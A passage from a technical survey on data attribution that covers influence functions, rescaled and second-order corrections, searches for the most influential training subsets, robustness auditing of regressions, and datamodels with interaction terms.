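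Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, independently studied the same problem, where the conclusion to be overturned is the sign of a regression coefficient. They also distinguish the sum of influence estimates from the sum of exact single-point effects, and note that the latter may not be exact for groups. Their theory makes no assumption about how labels arise, but it does consider an outlier in the limit as it moves far away. One of their failure cases is a small clump of points far from the rest, in which each point can hide the influence of the others, an effect statisticians have long called masking. Such a clump could occur in real data without anyone choosing a query to produce it.

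Influence functions can also fail because of the choice of output. Hu and colleagues give two outputs for which influence functions assign every example a score of zero: the loss on the original training set and the squared distance that the parameters move. Both are at their minimum at the original fit, so their first derivatives there are zero.

### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct the estimated effect of removing each example. For each one, they take a Newton step from the fitted parameters towards the optimum of the loss without that example. The step uses the gradient and Hessian of this remaining loss, whereas the ordinary influence estimate uses the Hessian for the full training set. In linear and logistic regression, the result is the ordinary influence estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the leverage of example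 i. In logistic regression, the leverage also depends on how uncertain the model is about the example. They add the corrected estimates to get a group effect, so the method is still additive by definition. In least squares, a Newton step reaches the optimum exactly, so the estimated group effect on a prediction is the sum of the exact leave-one-out effects.

The researchers tested the method with logistic regression on five binary classification tasks involving images, sounds and emails. They removed groups containing between 0.1% and 5% of the training set, chosen at random, from examples close together in feature space, or from those with the highest influence estimates. The outputs were predicted probabilities, test loss, and loss on the training set including the removed examples. The results are shown as scatter plots of predicted against actual changes, without a single accuracy figure.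 In nearly all of them, the rescaled predictions lie close to the line of perfect prediction and agree with those from a full Newton step for the whole group, which are not additive. Ordinary influence functions usually understate the change. The rescaled method was less accurate on the sound dataset and when the researchers reduced a set of film reviews to relatively few examples.

The rescaled method still ignores interactions between the removed examples, so its success suggests that most of the error of influence functions on these tasks came from misestimating the effect of removing each example alone. This was true even for many of the clustered groups, perhaps because examples that are close together in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions can still have small cross-leverages. The correction also helps explain why influence functions often rank groups well while understating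 their effects. If most examples have similar leverage, dividing by 1 − hᵢ changes all the scores by about the same factor. On the cat-versus-dog task, however, ordinary influence functions ranked the groups incorrectly because they underestimated effects to different degrees depending on how the groups were chosen.

The rescaled sum has a known bias for large random removals. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) show in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that multiplying the sum by n/(n − k), where k of n examples are removed, largely corrects this bias. The factor accounts for the smaller Hessian of the retained data, much like the factor for a simple average. In their tests on simulated data and film reviews, the corrected sum was about as accurate as a full Newton step for random groups. The correction doesn't change the LDS because the factor is the same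 for all groups of a given size.

Neither correction accounts for copies. In the regression with five copies, the rescaled sum predicts a drop in slope of 0.22 and the second correction raises this to 0.29, but the true drop is 0.75. The accuracy guarantee in *Rescaled Influence Functions* bounds the difference between the rescaled sum and a full Newton step using the largest interaction between any two examples, which in least squares is the largest cross-leverage. For random data with n examples and d features, cross-leverages are only about √d/n, and the rescaled sum is a good approximation when k is much smaller than n/√d. Identical copies have a cross-leverage equal to their full leverage, which is 0.15 in this regression. At that value, the guarantee applies only to groups of at most two examples, so it does not cover removing all five copies.

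## Searching for the most influential subset

The cases so far began with a known group, but an analyst who wants to know whether a result depends on a few training examples usually has to search for one. The most influential subset is the set of at most k training examples whose joint removal changes a chosen output most in a chosen direction. A closely related problem is to fix the change, such as a reversal of sign, and find the smallest set that produces it.

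Trying every set takes too long. A dataset of 400 examples has about 1.05 billion sets of four, which would take 33 years at one second per fit. For sets of 16 from 16,500 examples, Huang and colleagues estimate it would take more than 10⁴⁶ years. Even at a microsecond per set, checking all sets of 10 from 100 examples takes about 200 days, and sets of 11 take about four and a half years. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that a variant of the problem is NP-hard even for linear regression, so a fast algorithm that works on every dataset is unlikely to exist.

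### Removing the highest-scoring examples

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, avoid searching over subsets by assuming additivity. If a group's effect is the sum of its members' individual effects, the most influential set of k examples is the k examples with the highest scores.

1. Fit the model once and compute an influence estimate for every example.
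2. Sort the estimates and add them up from the top until the sum reaches the desired change, or until the set has k members.
3. Remove these examples and refit.

If refitting the model without the chosen set reverses the result, then removing that many points can reverse it, however crude the method that found the set. If the result doesn't reverse, removing another set of the same size might still reverse it.

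Broderick and colleagues applied the method to seven randomised trials of microcredit (small loans to people with little access to banks). Each regression estimates the difference in average business profit between households with expanded access to loans and a control group. None of the estimates was statistically significant at the 5% level. The table gives the number of households whose removal reversed the estimate's sign, and the number whose removal made the reversed estimate significant. The sample sizes for Mexico and Mongolia are exact, and the others are calculated from the published percentages and rounded.

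| Trial | Households | Estimated effect (standard error) | Removed to reverse the sign | Removed for a significant reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosnia | 1,200 | 37.5 (19.8) | 14 | 40 |
| Ethiopia | 3,100 | 7.3 (7.9) | 1 | 66 |
| India | 6,800 | 16.7 (11.8) | 6 | 32 |
| Mexico | 16,561 | −4.5 (5.9) | 1 | 15 |
| Mongolia | 961 | −0.34 (0.22) | 16 | 38 |
| Morocco | 5,500 | 17.5 (11.4) | 11 | 30 |
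| Philippines | 1,100 | 66.6 (78.1) | 9 | 58 |

In Mexico, removing one household changed the estimate from −4.5 to 0.4, and removing 15 raised it to 7.0 with a standard error of 2.5. Statistically significant results can also change sign when a small share of the data is removed. In a study of a health insurance lottery in Oregon with about 22,000 respondents, most effects had p-values well below 0.01, but removing around 0.5% of respondents reversed the sign for most outcomes.

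Interactions account for hardly any of the sensitivity in the microcredit trials. Each estimate is a difference between two averages, and removing households from one group doesn't affect the average of the other. Removing 16 households from a group of 500 changes that group's average by 499/484, or about 1.03, times the sum of the effects of removing each household alone. Additive scores work well here because some households have unusual profits but none has unusual features.

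Even without interactions, removing a chosen set of examples can have a much larger effect than removing a random one. Suppose an estimate comes from 10,000 examples whose effects add up exactly and follow a normal distribution. Removing a random 1% typically moves the estimate by about a tenth of a standard error, but removing the 1% with the highest scores moves it by 2.7 standard errors. With a million examples, removing the top 1% would move it by 27 standard errors, because the standard error shrinks as the sample grows while the effect of the removal stays the same. The LDS of the exact scores would be 1 at both sample sizes. Broderick and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to a low signal-to-noise ratio and show that it can arise in a correctly specified model without outliers.

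*Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) instead attributes the fragility of published regressions to heavy-tailed outcomes or correlated samples, and finds that classical robust regression greatly reduces this fragility. The two explanations are compatible if they concern different numbers of removals. In the normal case above, removing the ten highest-scoring samples out of 10,000 moves the estimate by only a third of a standard error, so reversing a clearly significant result by removing so few samples requires another factor, such as a few extreme outcomes.

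The sum of influence estimates can also be badly wrong. Broderick and colleagues fitted a more complex Bayesian model to all seven trials and tried to lower a parameter that describes how much the effect of microcredit varies between countries. They expected that removing 177 observations, 0.5% of the data, would lower the logarithm of this parameter from −2.3 to −4.1. When they refitted the model without those observations, it rose to −0.15.

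### Removing one example at a time

In 2021, Kuschnig and colleagues proposed an adaptive version for linear regression, similar to a procedure that statisticians suggested in 1980 for detecting outliers. It removes the example with the largest effect, refits the model, recalculates the effects of the remaining examples, and repeats, so each choice takes the earlier removals into account.

In the six-point regression from the previous section, ranking by single effects selects the points at −2 and 2, whose joint removal raises the prediction by 0.83. The adaptive search also starts by removing the point at −2. After the refit, removing the point at 2 would lower the prediction, so the search removes the point at 1 instead, for a total increase of 0.99. Removing the best pair, the points at 1 and 2, raises the prediction by 1.38, but the search cannot find this pair because it never puts a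 removed point back.

Hu and colleagues' other theorems cover regressions with two exceptional examples. For some of these regressions, they prove that the adaptive search finds the best set of at most two examples. They assume that removing either exceptional example alone raises the output, but that removing both raises it less than removing only the more influential one (cancellation). They also assume that the more influential one belongs to the best set.

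The result depends largely on this last condition. If the first example removed belongs to the best pair, the second step finds that pair for any model, not only linear regression, because it compares the exact effects of all pairs containing that example. The six-point dataset violates the condition, since the point at −2 has the largest single effect but is not in the best pair. Hu and colleagues leave sets of more than two examples to future work.

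Clusters of copies can also violate the condition. Suppose the previous section's two clusters of five copies each have no cross-leverage between them, and removing one copy raises the output by 1 in the high-leverage cluster and by 2 in the low-leverage cluster. The adaptive search starts with the low-leverage cluster and stays there, because each removal increases the effect of removing another copy from that cluster. Its five removals raise the output by 12.7, but removing the high-leverage cluster would have raised it by 17.

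Hu and colleagues compared the adaptive search with one-pass selection on three real datasets, using linear regression on Concrete (the strength of concrete samples), logistic regression on the tabular Waveform dataset, and a small two-layer neural network on MNIST (handwritten digits). For each test example and each method, they removed the k selected training examples and retrained the model. On all three datasets, at every k they tried, the adaptive search had a larger average effect and had the larger effect on more of the test examples. They plot these gains but don't give numbers for them in the text.

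The neural network experiments averaged over five random seeds, so each step of a full adaptive search would have meant retraining five networks. They used approximations to reduce this computation. The results show that recalculating the scores helps even outside linear regression. The best possible set is unknown for these datasets, so it's unclear how close either method came to it.

### Tests with a known reversal

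Huang and colleagues tested whether different methods can find a subset of at most 1% of a dataset whose removal reverses the sign of a regression coefficient. They used three synthetic datasets with outliers and three real ones. Removing 172 of 65,539 measurements is enough to reverse the sign in the data on gene expression in mice. Removing three of 340 data points is enough in the house price data, and removing one of about 130 birds is enough in the sparrow data.

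In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (2023), Freund and Hopkins tested the one-pass and adaptive methods alongside two optimisation methods that look directly for a small reversing set. NetApprox, by Moitra and Rohatgi, tries a selection of possible coefficient vectors and calculates how much data would have to be removed to reach each one. The other method is a mathematical program solved with the commercial optimiser Gurobi. The solver can start from scratch or from the solution to an easier version that allows fractional weights. The running times below are for 75,000 simulated examples with 50 features, except in the last row.

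| Method | Synthetic tests failed | Real tests failed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, influence estimates | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.03 seconds |
| One pass, exact single effects | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.05 seconds |
| Adaptive, influence estimates | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 63 seconds |
| Adaptive, exact single effects | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 76 seconds |
| NetApprox | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 60 minutes |
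| Gurobi, from scratch | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 4 minutes |
| Gurobi, from fractional solution | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 66 minutes with 10 features |

The adaptive search with exact effects was the only method to pass every test, and Huang and colleagues recommend using it together with plots of the data. But they could confirm that a real dataset had a reversing set only if at least one method found one, so the tests excluded any real dataset where every method missed an existing set. They also give artificial examples in which the adaptive search fails, although they found no realistic ones.

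One of their synthetic datasets has 1,000 points in a main cloud and a clump of ten points far away. The fitted slope is 0.52 with all the data and −0.99 without the clump. Because of masking, both one-pass methods select some points from the clump and some from the main cloud, and removing those points leaves the slope positive.

Random subsets would rarely reveal this. About 98% of random halves contain between two and eight points from the clump, and the positions of the two clouds imply a slope between about 0.45 and 0.56 for those halves. As with the ten redundant copies, every subset in an LDS test with 100 subsets would usually contain at least one point from the group, so the sign would not change.

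### Exact search for one coefficient

If a regression has only one coefficient, there is now a fast method that finds the best set exactly. Let aᵢ be the influence estimate of example i and hᵢ its leverage. By the removal formula in the previous section, the effect of removing S is the sum of aᵢ over S divided by 1 minus the sum of hᵢ over S. This effect exceeds a given number η exactly when

sum over S of (aᵢ + ηhᵢ) > η.

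For a fixed η, the left-hand side is additive, so the set with the best chance of exceeding η is the k examples with the highest aᵢ + ηhᵢ. *Finding Most Influential Sets* uses this to replace the search with a short series of rankings. The method starts with η = 0, selects the top k examples, calculates their true joint effect, and repeats with that effect as the new η. When the selected set stops changing, it is the best set of size k.

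Suppose we want to find the most influential pair of examples. Two examples of type A each have an influence estimate of 0.10 and leverage of 0.05, and two of type B each have an influence estimate of 0.07 and leverage of 0.30. All other examples have negative influence estimates and little leverage, so no method selects them.

| Method | Selected pair | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | A and A | 0.22 |
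| Adaptive search | A and B | 0.26 |
| Exact method | B and B | 0.35 |

The exact method also starts with the two A examples, because at η = 0 it ranks by influence alone. At η = 0.22, the values are 0.11 for A and 0.14 for B, so it switches to the two B examples. Their joint effect is 0.35, and at η = 0.35 they still rank first, so it stops. The final scores are additive and still give the right pair, but calculating them requires the joint effect.

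In small simulated datasets, the method always found the same optimum as exhaustive search. With a million examples and k = 100,000, it took less than 0.2 seconds. In the microcredit trials, it reversed the sign in every country with at most 15 removals, whereas summed influence estimates gave 16 for Mongolia. The adaptive search usually came close to the largest possible effect, although often with a different set. In Mongolia, however, it fell short of that maximum in one direction because of an early choice, and the gap grew as it removed more households.

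The method works only when the group effect is a simple ratio of this kind. When a regression includes other variables, *Finding Most Influential Sets* adjusts for them first and keeps the adjustment fixed as examples are removed. The answer is exact for the adjusted data, but refitting the full regression could give a slightly different one.

### Proving that no small set exists

If removing a set of data points reverses a result, the size of that set is an upper bound on the number of removals needed. A failed search for a smaller set doesn't show that the result is robust, because that requires a lower bound, which is a proof that no set below a certain size would reverse it.

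Moitra and Rohatgi developed algorithms with such guarantees for least squares. Freund and Hopkins later developed methods meant to be more practical, including a fast one for difference-in-differences, a design that compares changes over time between groups. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024) report in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* that these earlier methods gave no useful lower bounds in practice for datasets with four or more features. Some had running times that grow exponentially with the number of features, and others needed very strong assumptions about the data.

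Rubinstein and Hopkins introduced two algorithms whose bounds are valid for any dataset. The first, ACRE, splits a group effect into an additive part, which is easy to maximise, and a higher-order part, which it bounds for all sets of a given size. ACRE's bounds are nearly tight if the features and labels are well behaved, but poor for categorical features such as country or region, because removing every member of a category leaves its coefficient undetermined. The second algorithm, OHARE, handles these features separately.

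They tested OHARE on 14 regressions from three economics studies. The table shows four of them, with the size of the smallest reversing set that earlier search methods found and the minimum size that OHARE proves such a set must have. The first regression comes from a study of whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth, and the next two come from a study of cash transfers in Mexican villages.

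| Regression | Examples | Features | Smallest set found | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth figures of dictatorships | 3,895 | 209 | 110 | 29 |
| Cash transfers, non-poor households, first period | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| Cash transfers, poor households, third period | 10,368 | 18 | 555 | 178 |
| Oregon health insurance, self-rated health | 23,361 | 18 | 257 | 77 |

In the second row, the bounds meet, so five is the smallest number of removals that reverses the sign. In the first row, the minimum could be anywhere from 29 to 110. The lower bound still rules out a reversal by removing 0.7% of the data or less.

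The same algorithms apply to attribution for linear models. If the chosen output is the prediction for a new query, the smallest reversing set is the smallest group of training examples whose removal moves that prediction across a decision boundary. The implementation can handle about 30,000 examples and 1,000 features on one processor core, and memory is the main limit. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe least squares as a step toward more complex models such as neural networks, but their guarantees do not cover those models.

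### The objection to the linear datamodeling score

Hu and colleagues use the failures of one-pass selection to question the LDS. Because the LDS adds up scores, they ask whether a higher LDS means that an attribution method is better or that it fits an additive assumption that may be flawed. They call for evaluation metrics that capture how an example's influence depends on the other training data.

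One can reply that the LDS measures average predictive accuracy over random subsets, not worst-case accuracy, which seems right as a description of the metric. Assuming additivity is also not enough for a method to get a high LDS, because its sums have to match the ranking of the retrained models' outputs.

The objection still applies when people use the LDS to decide which method is best in general. For the redundant pair of documents, leave-one-out effects correctly predict single deletions, while average effects rank random subsets better. Average effects get the higher LDS because they answer a different question, not because they answer the same one more accurately. The standard procedure also assumes that a method's prediction for a group is a sum. That is easier to fix, since one can correlate each method's own prediction for a subset with the retrained output.

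A high LDS is also weak evidence that a method will find the most influential subset. In the six-point regression, single effects have an LDS of 0.94, but using them to choose the most influential pair gives the wrong one. The usual LDS test checks about a hundred sets chosen without regard to their effects. A search instead picks one set from possibly billions, and it tends to pick sets whose effects the scores overestimate and miss those they underestimate.

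Different uses require different guarantees. Average accuracy is enough for predicting which random losses of training data would affect a model most, and the LDS measures it well. Showing that a result is fragile takes only one set whose removal reverses it, confirmed by a refit, so the search method needs no guarantee. If a publisher asks a company to delete its documents, the company already knows which documents to remove and can measure their effect by retraining without them. But a claim that no 20 documents could change a model's answer covers every set of that size, so it requires an exact search or a proven lower bound. None of the methods above provides either for a neural network.

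## Removing and adding chosen groups of examples

Retraining without a chosen group of examples, such as all the data from one supplier, directly measures how far the sum of their scores is from the actual effect of removing them. Several papers report such experiments for groups chosen by similarity, source or score.

### Groups chosen to be difficult

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested summed influence estimates for logistic regression. They used five classification datasets, including hospital records, emails and images, with between 1,800 and 55,000 training examples each. For each dataset, they built about 1,700 groups ranging from 0.25% to 25% of the training set and retrained the model once without each group.

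| How they chose the group | Groups per dataset |
|---|---|
| Similar values of one feature | 100 |
| Same cluster of feature vectors | 100 |
| Same cluster of loss gradients | 100 |
| Random examples of one class | up to 100 |
| Random examples of any class | 100 |
| High positive influence on a test example's loss | 600 |
| High negative influence on a test example's loss | 600 |

They designed most of these groups to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible, but the estimates still ranked the groups' effects well. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 for every dataset and for all three outputs they tried: the prediction for a test example, its loss, and the loss on the removed examples. But the predicted effects were usually too small, often by a wide margin, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

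These correlations are not directly comparable with an LDS, which uses subsets of one size. Koh and colleagues pooled groups whose sizes differed by a factor of up to 100, and larger groups tend to have larger effects. For the loss on the removed examples, where every effect is positive, the number of examples removed would probably correlate positively with the effect. About 70% of the groups also came from the extremes of the influence estimates being tested, which widens the range of predicted effects and makes them easier to rank.

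Koh and colleagues also tested groups defined by source. One dataset contains texts about chemicals and diseases, labelled by 28 short programs, each of which can abstain. The estimated effects of removing each program's examples on test loss had a Spearman correlation of 1 with the actual effects. Programs that labelled more texts had more influence, so group size may explain much of this result. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs written by 380 crowdworkers, the number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. The correlation between estimated and actual effects was lower in this dataset, between 0.77 and 0.86 depending on the genre of the text. The classifier was also only 50.4% accurate on a task with three possible answers.

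### Right order, wrong size

To explain these results, Koh and colleagues compared the influence estimates with a Newton step for the whole group, which uses the Hessian of the retained data. The Newton step was close to the actual effect in most of their tests. So, as in linear regression, most of the error in the influence estimates came from using the Hessian of the full training set.

For k copies of one example, each with leverage h, the Newton step divides the summed influence estimate for the model's raw prediction by 1 − kh, as the exact formula does in least squares. The influence estimate is therefore always too small compared with the Newton estimate. Regularisation, a penalty of strength λ on large parameters, limits this error by keeping the Newton estimate to at most 1 + σ/λ times the influence estimate, where σ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian before adding the penalty.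 The points on a plot of predicted against actual effects therefore lie approximately within a cone.

Whether the predicted ranking matches the actual one depends on how the correction factor varies between groups. Suppose three groups have predicted effects of 1, 2 and 3. If the correction factors are 1.5, 2 and 3, the actual effects are 1.5, 4 and 9. The last prediction is too small by a factor of three, but the rank correlation is 1. If the factors are 5, 1.5 and 1.1, the actual effects are 5, 3 and 3.3, and the rank correlation is −0.5.

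In the experiments, σ/λ was large, so the theory allowed the points to spread across a wide cone, but those for the loss on the removed examples lay close to a single curve. Koh and colleagues do not explain why. Group size may be part of the reason, because a larger group tends to have both a larger summed estimate and a larger combined leverage, so the correction factors grow with the predictions and preserve their order.

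They also constructed datasets where the ranking fails. In one, with 120 training points and 60 features, they chose pairs of points for which the influence estimate and the Newton step move the parameters in very different directions. They found a query for which the two predictions are almost uncorrelated and sometimes have opposite signs. In another, each group they removed consisted of copies of a single point, but the correction factor varied so much between groups that the influence estimates ranked the groups poorly.

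### Correcting the change in parameters

An influence estimate for a group uses two linear approximations. The first is that the parameters change in proportion to the weight removed from the group, and the second is that the output changes in proportion to the change in the parameters. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term to the first approximation.

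Let q be the share of the training set in the group S, H the average Hessian over the full training set, and H_S the average Hessian over the group. Let Δ be the usual first-order change in the parameters divided by 1 − q, which accounts for the greater weight of each retained example. The corrected change is then

Δ − (q/(1 − q))·(I − H⁻¹H_S)·Δ.

The correction is zero if the group has the same average curvature as the full dataset. If the group supplies more than its share of the curvature in the direction of Δ, the correction increases the predicted change. The derivation drops the loss's third derivatives, which are zero in least squares.

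In the earlier regression with five copies at x = 3 and fifteen other examples at x = 1, removing the copies lowers the slope by 0.75. The sum of influence estimates predicts a drop of 0.19, and the second-order estimate predicts 0.42. The second-order estimate accounts for part of the interaction between the copies, but the higher-order terms are also large because the copies' combined leverage is 0.75.

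Basu and colleagues tested the correction with logistic regression on handwritten digits, measuring Pearson correlation separately for each group size. For groups from a single digit class, the correction raised the correlation by at least 15% at every size. For random groups, it made little difference when the groups were small, but raised the correlation by more than 55% when the removed group was half of the training set.

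The last result shows that influence functions can rank random halves, the usual setting of the LDS, much less accurately than a method with interaction terms, even for logistic regression. Other additive scores might still do as well as that method, because weights fitted to random halves would absorb part of every interaction.

The second-order correction helped only marginally on a neural network with two hidden layers. Both the first-order and second-order versions underestimated the effects of removing 10% to 50% of the digits, and neither correlated significantly with the actual effects. Basu and colleagues suggest that removing so much data moves a deep network too far for a local approximation to be accurate.

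They also used their formula to search for influential groups. On simulated data, the groups found this way had larger estimated effects than groups chosen by summing the scores of individual examples. But they estimated these effects with the same second-order formula that the search maximised, so the comparison does not show that the selected groups would also have larger effects if the model were retrained.

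### Correcting the change in output

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* adds a second-order term to the other approximation, the one from parameters to output. Let uᵢ = H⁻¹∇Lᵢ, and let u_S be the sum of the uᵢ over the group. With n training examples, the usual first-order estimate of the change in parameters is u_S/n. Expanding the output f to second order around the trained parameters gives

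effect of removing S ≈ (1/n)·∇fᵀu_S + (1/2n²)·u_SᵀH_f u_S,

where H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. The first term is the usual additive estimate. The second expands into a sum over all ordered pairs in the group, with

κᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀH_f uⱼ

for each pair. If the output curves upwards in every direction, κᵢⱼ is positive when the two examples move the parameters in similar directions and negative when they move them in opposite directions. The sum also includes the terms κᵢᵢ, which depend on one example each and are therefore additive. Part of any improvement from the new term could come from these better single-example scores.

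For logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, the paper derives

κ_ab = (p_a − y_a)(p_b − y_b)·⟨x_a, x_b⟩,

where p is the predicted probability of label 1, y is the label, and ⟨x_a, x_b⟩ measures the similarity of the features, weighted by the curvature of the training loss and the output. Suppose two examples have similar features, so that this last factor is positive, and the model gives both a probability of 0.6. If both have label 1, the first two factors multiply to (−0.4)(−0.4) = 0.16. If one has label 1 and the other label 0, they multiply to (−0.4)(0.6) = −0.24.

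When the output is a loss, a positive κ means that adding both examples lowers the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects. Similar examples with the same label are therefore redundant, while similar examples with different labels are complementary. The researchers relate the second case to the familiar idea that similar examples from different classes help a classifier locate the boundary between them. A negative κ alone does not show that the examples help in this way, because it can also arise when two harmful changes cancel. Suppose a parameter already has its best value, and adding one example moves it up by 1 while adding the other moves it down by 1. Each addition alone raises the loss, but together they leave it unchanged, so κ is negative.

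### A retraining test with similar groups

The researchers tested the estimate on six combinations of dataset and model: logistic regression and a small neural network on MNIST, small networks on FashionMNIST (images of clothing) and two regression datasets, and a larger image classifier on CIFAR-10. For each combination, they built 50 groups, each containing a random training example and the 399 others for which the model's output was most similar. On the smallest dataset, they used groups of 100. They retrained the model without each group in turn and measured the change in average loss on held-out data.

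The rank correlation of ordinary influence functions with the true effects ranged from high on MNIST to near zero in harder settings. Adding the interaction term gave the highest correlation in all six settings, with gains of up to 0.67. With 50 groups, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14, so chance is unlikely to explain the largest gain. Basu and colleagues' correction gave unstable results, and combining it with the interaction term was either about as good as using the interaction term alone or much worse. The researchers suggest that this is because a neural network's trained parameters may not change smoothly as the weight of a group changes, whereas the loss is a smooth function of the parameters.

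The choice of output may have favoured the new term. If the held-out data resemble the training data, the average held-out loss is near its minimum at the trained parameters, so its gradient is small and so is the first-order estimate. In the extreme case, where the output is the loss on the original training set, every influence estimate is zero. There is no particular reason to expect the output in a standard LDS test, such as the margin for one query, to be near a minimum, so the gain there could be smaller. The paper reports no comparison with random groups, so the test does not separate the effect of similarity from the effect of this output.

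The interaction-aware estimate leaves out the interactions that dominated in linear regression, because it still treats the change in parameters as a sum over examples. In the regression with five copies, the output is the slope, which is a parameter, so H_f is zero and the estimate of the drop is no better than the ordinary influence estimate. The interaction-aware estimate also leaves out interactions among three or more examples. For networks, it relies on an approximate Hessian, which the researchers name as a limitation.

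### Choosing a group to add

Koh and colleagues note that influence functions tend to overestimate the effect of adding a group, for the same reason that they underestimate the effect of removing one. If we fit the same regression to the fifteen examples at x = 1 and then add the five copies, the summed estimate predicts that the slope will rise by 3. It actually rises by 0.75, because each copy reduces the effect of the next.

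Selecting the highest-scoring examples for training makes this worse, because redundant examples have similar scores and tend to rank high together. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* addresses this by choosing examples one at a time. If R is the set already chosen, the next example is the one that minimises

−(1/n)·∇fᵀuᵢ + (1/n²)·(sum of κᵢⱼ over j in R) + κᵢᵢ/(2n²).

The first term rewards examples that lower the loss on their own, and the second penalises examples that resemble those in R. Unlike the adaptive search in regression, this method doesn't refit the model after each choice.

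The researchers first selected training sets from pools of 5,000 images from MNIST and FashionMNIST. Small sets chosen by ordinary influence scores came mostly from a few classes, and networks trained on them had a higher held-out loss than networks trained on random sets. When the selection included the interaction term, the sets represented the classes about as evenly as random sets did, and networks trained on them had a lower held-out loss than networks trained on random sets.

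They then fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 13,534 examples chosen from a pool of about 270,000 instructions with responses. They made a separate selection for each of seven benchmarks and averaged the results over five seeds. Among the alternative methods, LESS ranks examples by how similar their gradients are to those of the target task, while RDS+ and NV-Embed compare representations of the text. The table shows four of the benchmarks and the average over all seven.

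| Selection method | GSM8K | AQuA | HellaSwag | ECQA | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.75 | 24.65 | 56.46 | 69.85 | 63.00 |
| Additive influence | 19.35 | 20.63 | 48.66 | 69.52 | 57.31 |
| LESS | 41.83 | 8.82 | 62.11 | 71.19 | 61.17 |
| RDS+ | 58.44 | 24.65 | 52.19 | 70.88 | 61.09 |
| NV-Embed | 57.97 | 8.43 | 53.94 | 71.75 | 61.82 |
| With interaction term | 52.69 | 30.94 | 63.43 | 71.17 | 66.85 |

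Additive influence did worse than random selection on six of the seven benchmarks, while influence with the interaction term did better than random selection on all seven. Both methods used the same gradients, and the interaction term added less than a minute of computation per benchmark. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, accounts for more than two-thirds of the average gap between additive influence and random selection, and for half of the average gap between the two influence methods.

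GSM8K is also where both methods based on text representations did better than the interaction term. The researchers suggest that retrieving near-identical examples works well there because the problems are so alike. Similar examples may still help on such a narrow task, so penalising similarity can exclude useful ones.

Redundancy plausibly explains why additive influence gave poor results, but the evidence comes mainly from the image experiments, where the researchers measured the mix of classes. The language-model experiment also involved a larger extrapolation. Its scores estimated the effect of adding examples to a random sample on which the model had already been fine-tuned, whereas the final model was trained only on the selected examples.

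### Removing the highest-scoring examples

Another common test removes the training examples that a method scores highest for a query, retrains the model, and measures how much the output changes. Each method chooses its own group, and the method whose group has the larger effect ranks higher. The size of the predicted effect doesn't matter, nor does the order of the examples outside the group.

Park and colleagues applied this test to CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Removing the examples with the highest TRAK scores weakened the match between an image and its caption more than removing the same number of examples chosen by TracIn or by similarity in the model's own representation. The experiments that introduced SOURCE measured how many correctly classified test examples became misclassified after the removal. Removing the examples chosen by SOURCE, which also had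 the higher LDS, generally caused more of these errors than removing those chosen by TRAK or influence functions.

In *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023) used both tests to evaluate D-TRAK, a variant of TRAK that replaces the gradient of the training loss with the gradient of a different function. This change has no theoretical justification, but D-TRAK had a higher LDS than TRAK, and removing its highest-scoring training images changed the regenerated images more than removing TRAK's did.

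This agreement supports the LDS. The D-TRAK result is especially useful because there was no theoretical reason to expect the variant to do better on either test. The ranking of methods on random subsets also held for groups that random sampling would almost never produce. This is likely because both tests favour methods that identify the examples with large individual effects, which contribute most to the variation between random subsets and also make up the top of the list.

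The agreement may not extend to groups chosen for similarity. In the test with similar groups, TRAK and TracIn did about as well as ordinary influence functions, but in Park and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, TRAK had a much higher LDS than both other methods. The experiments used different versions of influence functions and different outputs, so this is only weak evidence of a disagreement. Measuring both the LDS and the correlation on similar groups for the same scores would give a cleaner comparison.

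Removing the highest-scoring examples can also miss a redundant group entirely. In the earlier case of ten redundant copies among 1,000 ordinary examples, the ten examples with the highest weights in the best linear fit would all be ordinary ones. This would be true even if removing all ten copies lowered the output ten times as much as removing ten ordinary examples, because each copy's weight would still be only a fifth of an ordinary example's. Every method in a comparison could miss such a group, and the removal test could still rank the methods in the same order as the LDS.

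## Datamodels that include interactions

Instead of correcting the estimate for each chosen group, one can build interactions into the datamodel itself. A quadratic datamodel adds a term for every pair of training examples,

f(S) ≈ θ₀ + sum over i of θᵢzᵢ + sum over i < j of θᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ,

and a cubic one also adds a term for every three. After fitting such a datamodel to the outputs of retrained models, one can use it to predict the effect of removing any group. If it predicts new subsets better than a linear datamodel with equally well-estimated weights, the difference shows how much of the output comes from interactions.

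The obstacle is the number of terms. With n units there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples.

| Units | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 24 | 276 | 2,024 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 20.7 million |
| 50,000 | 1.25 billion | 21 trillion |

For CIFAR-10, in the last row, even the almost four million classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues trained would provide only one outcome for every 300 pair weights. Most studies of interactions therefore use eight to 50 units, each a group of examples or a whole task, so they cannot detect interactions within a unit.

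Another option is to keep single examples as the units and look for a small number of important interactions. Butler and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10. For randomly selected test images, they found redundancy between very similar training images and joint effects of images from different classes.

### Kernel surrogates

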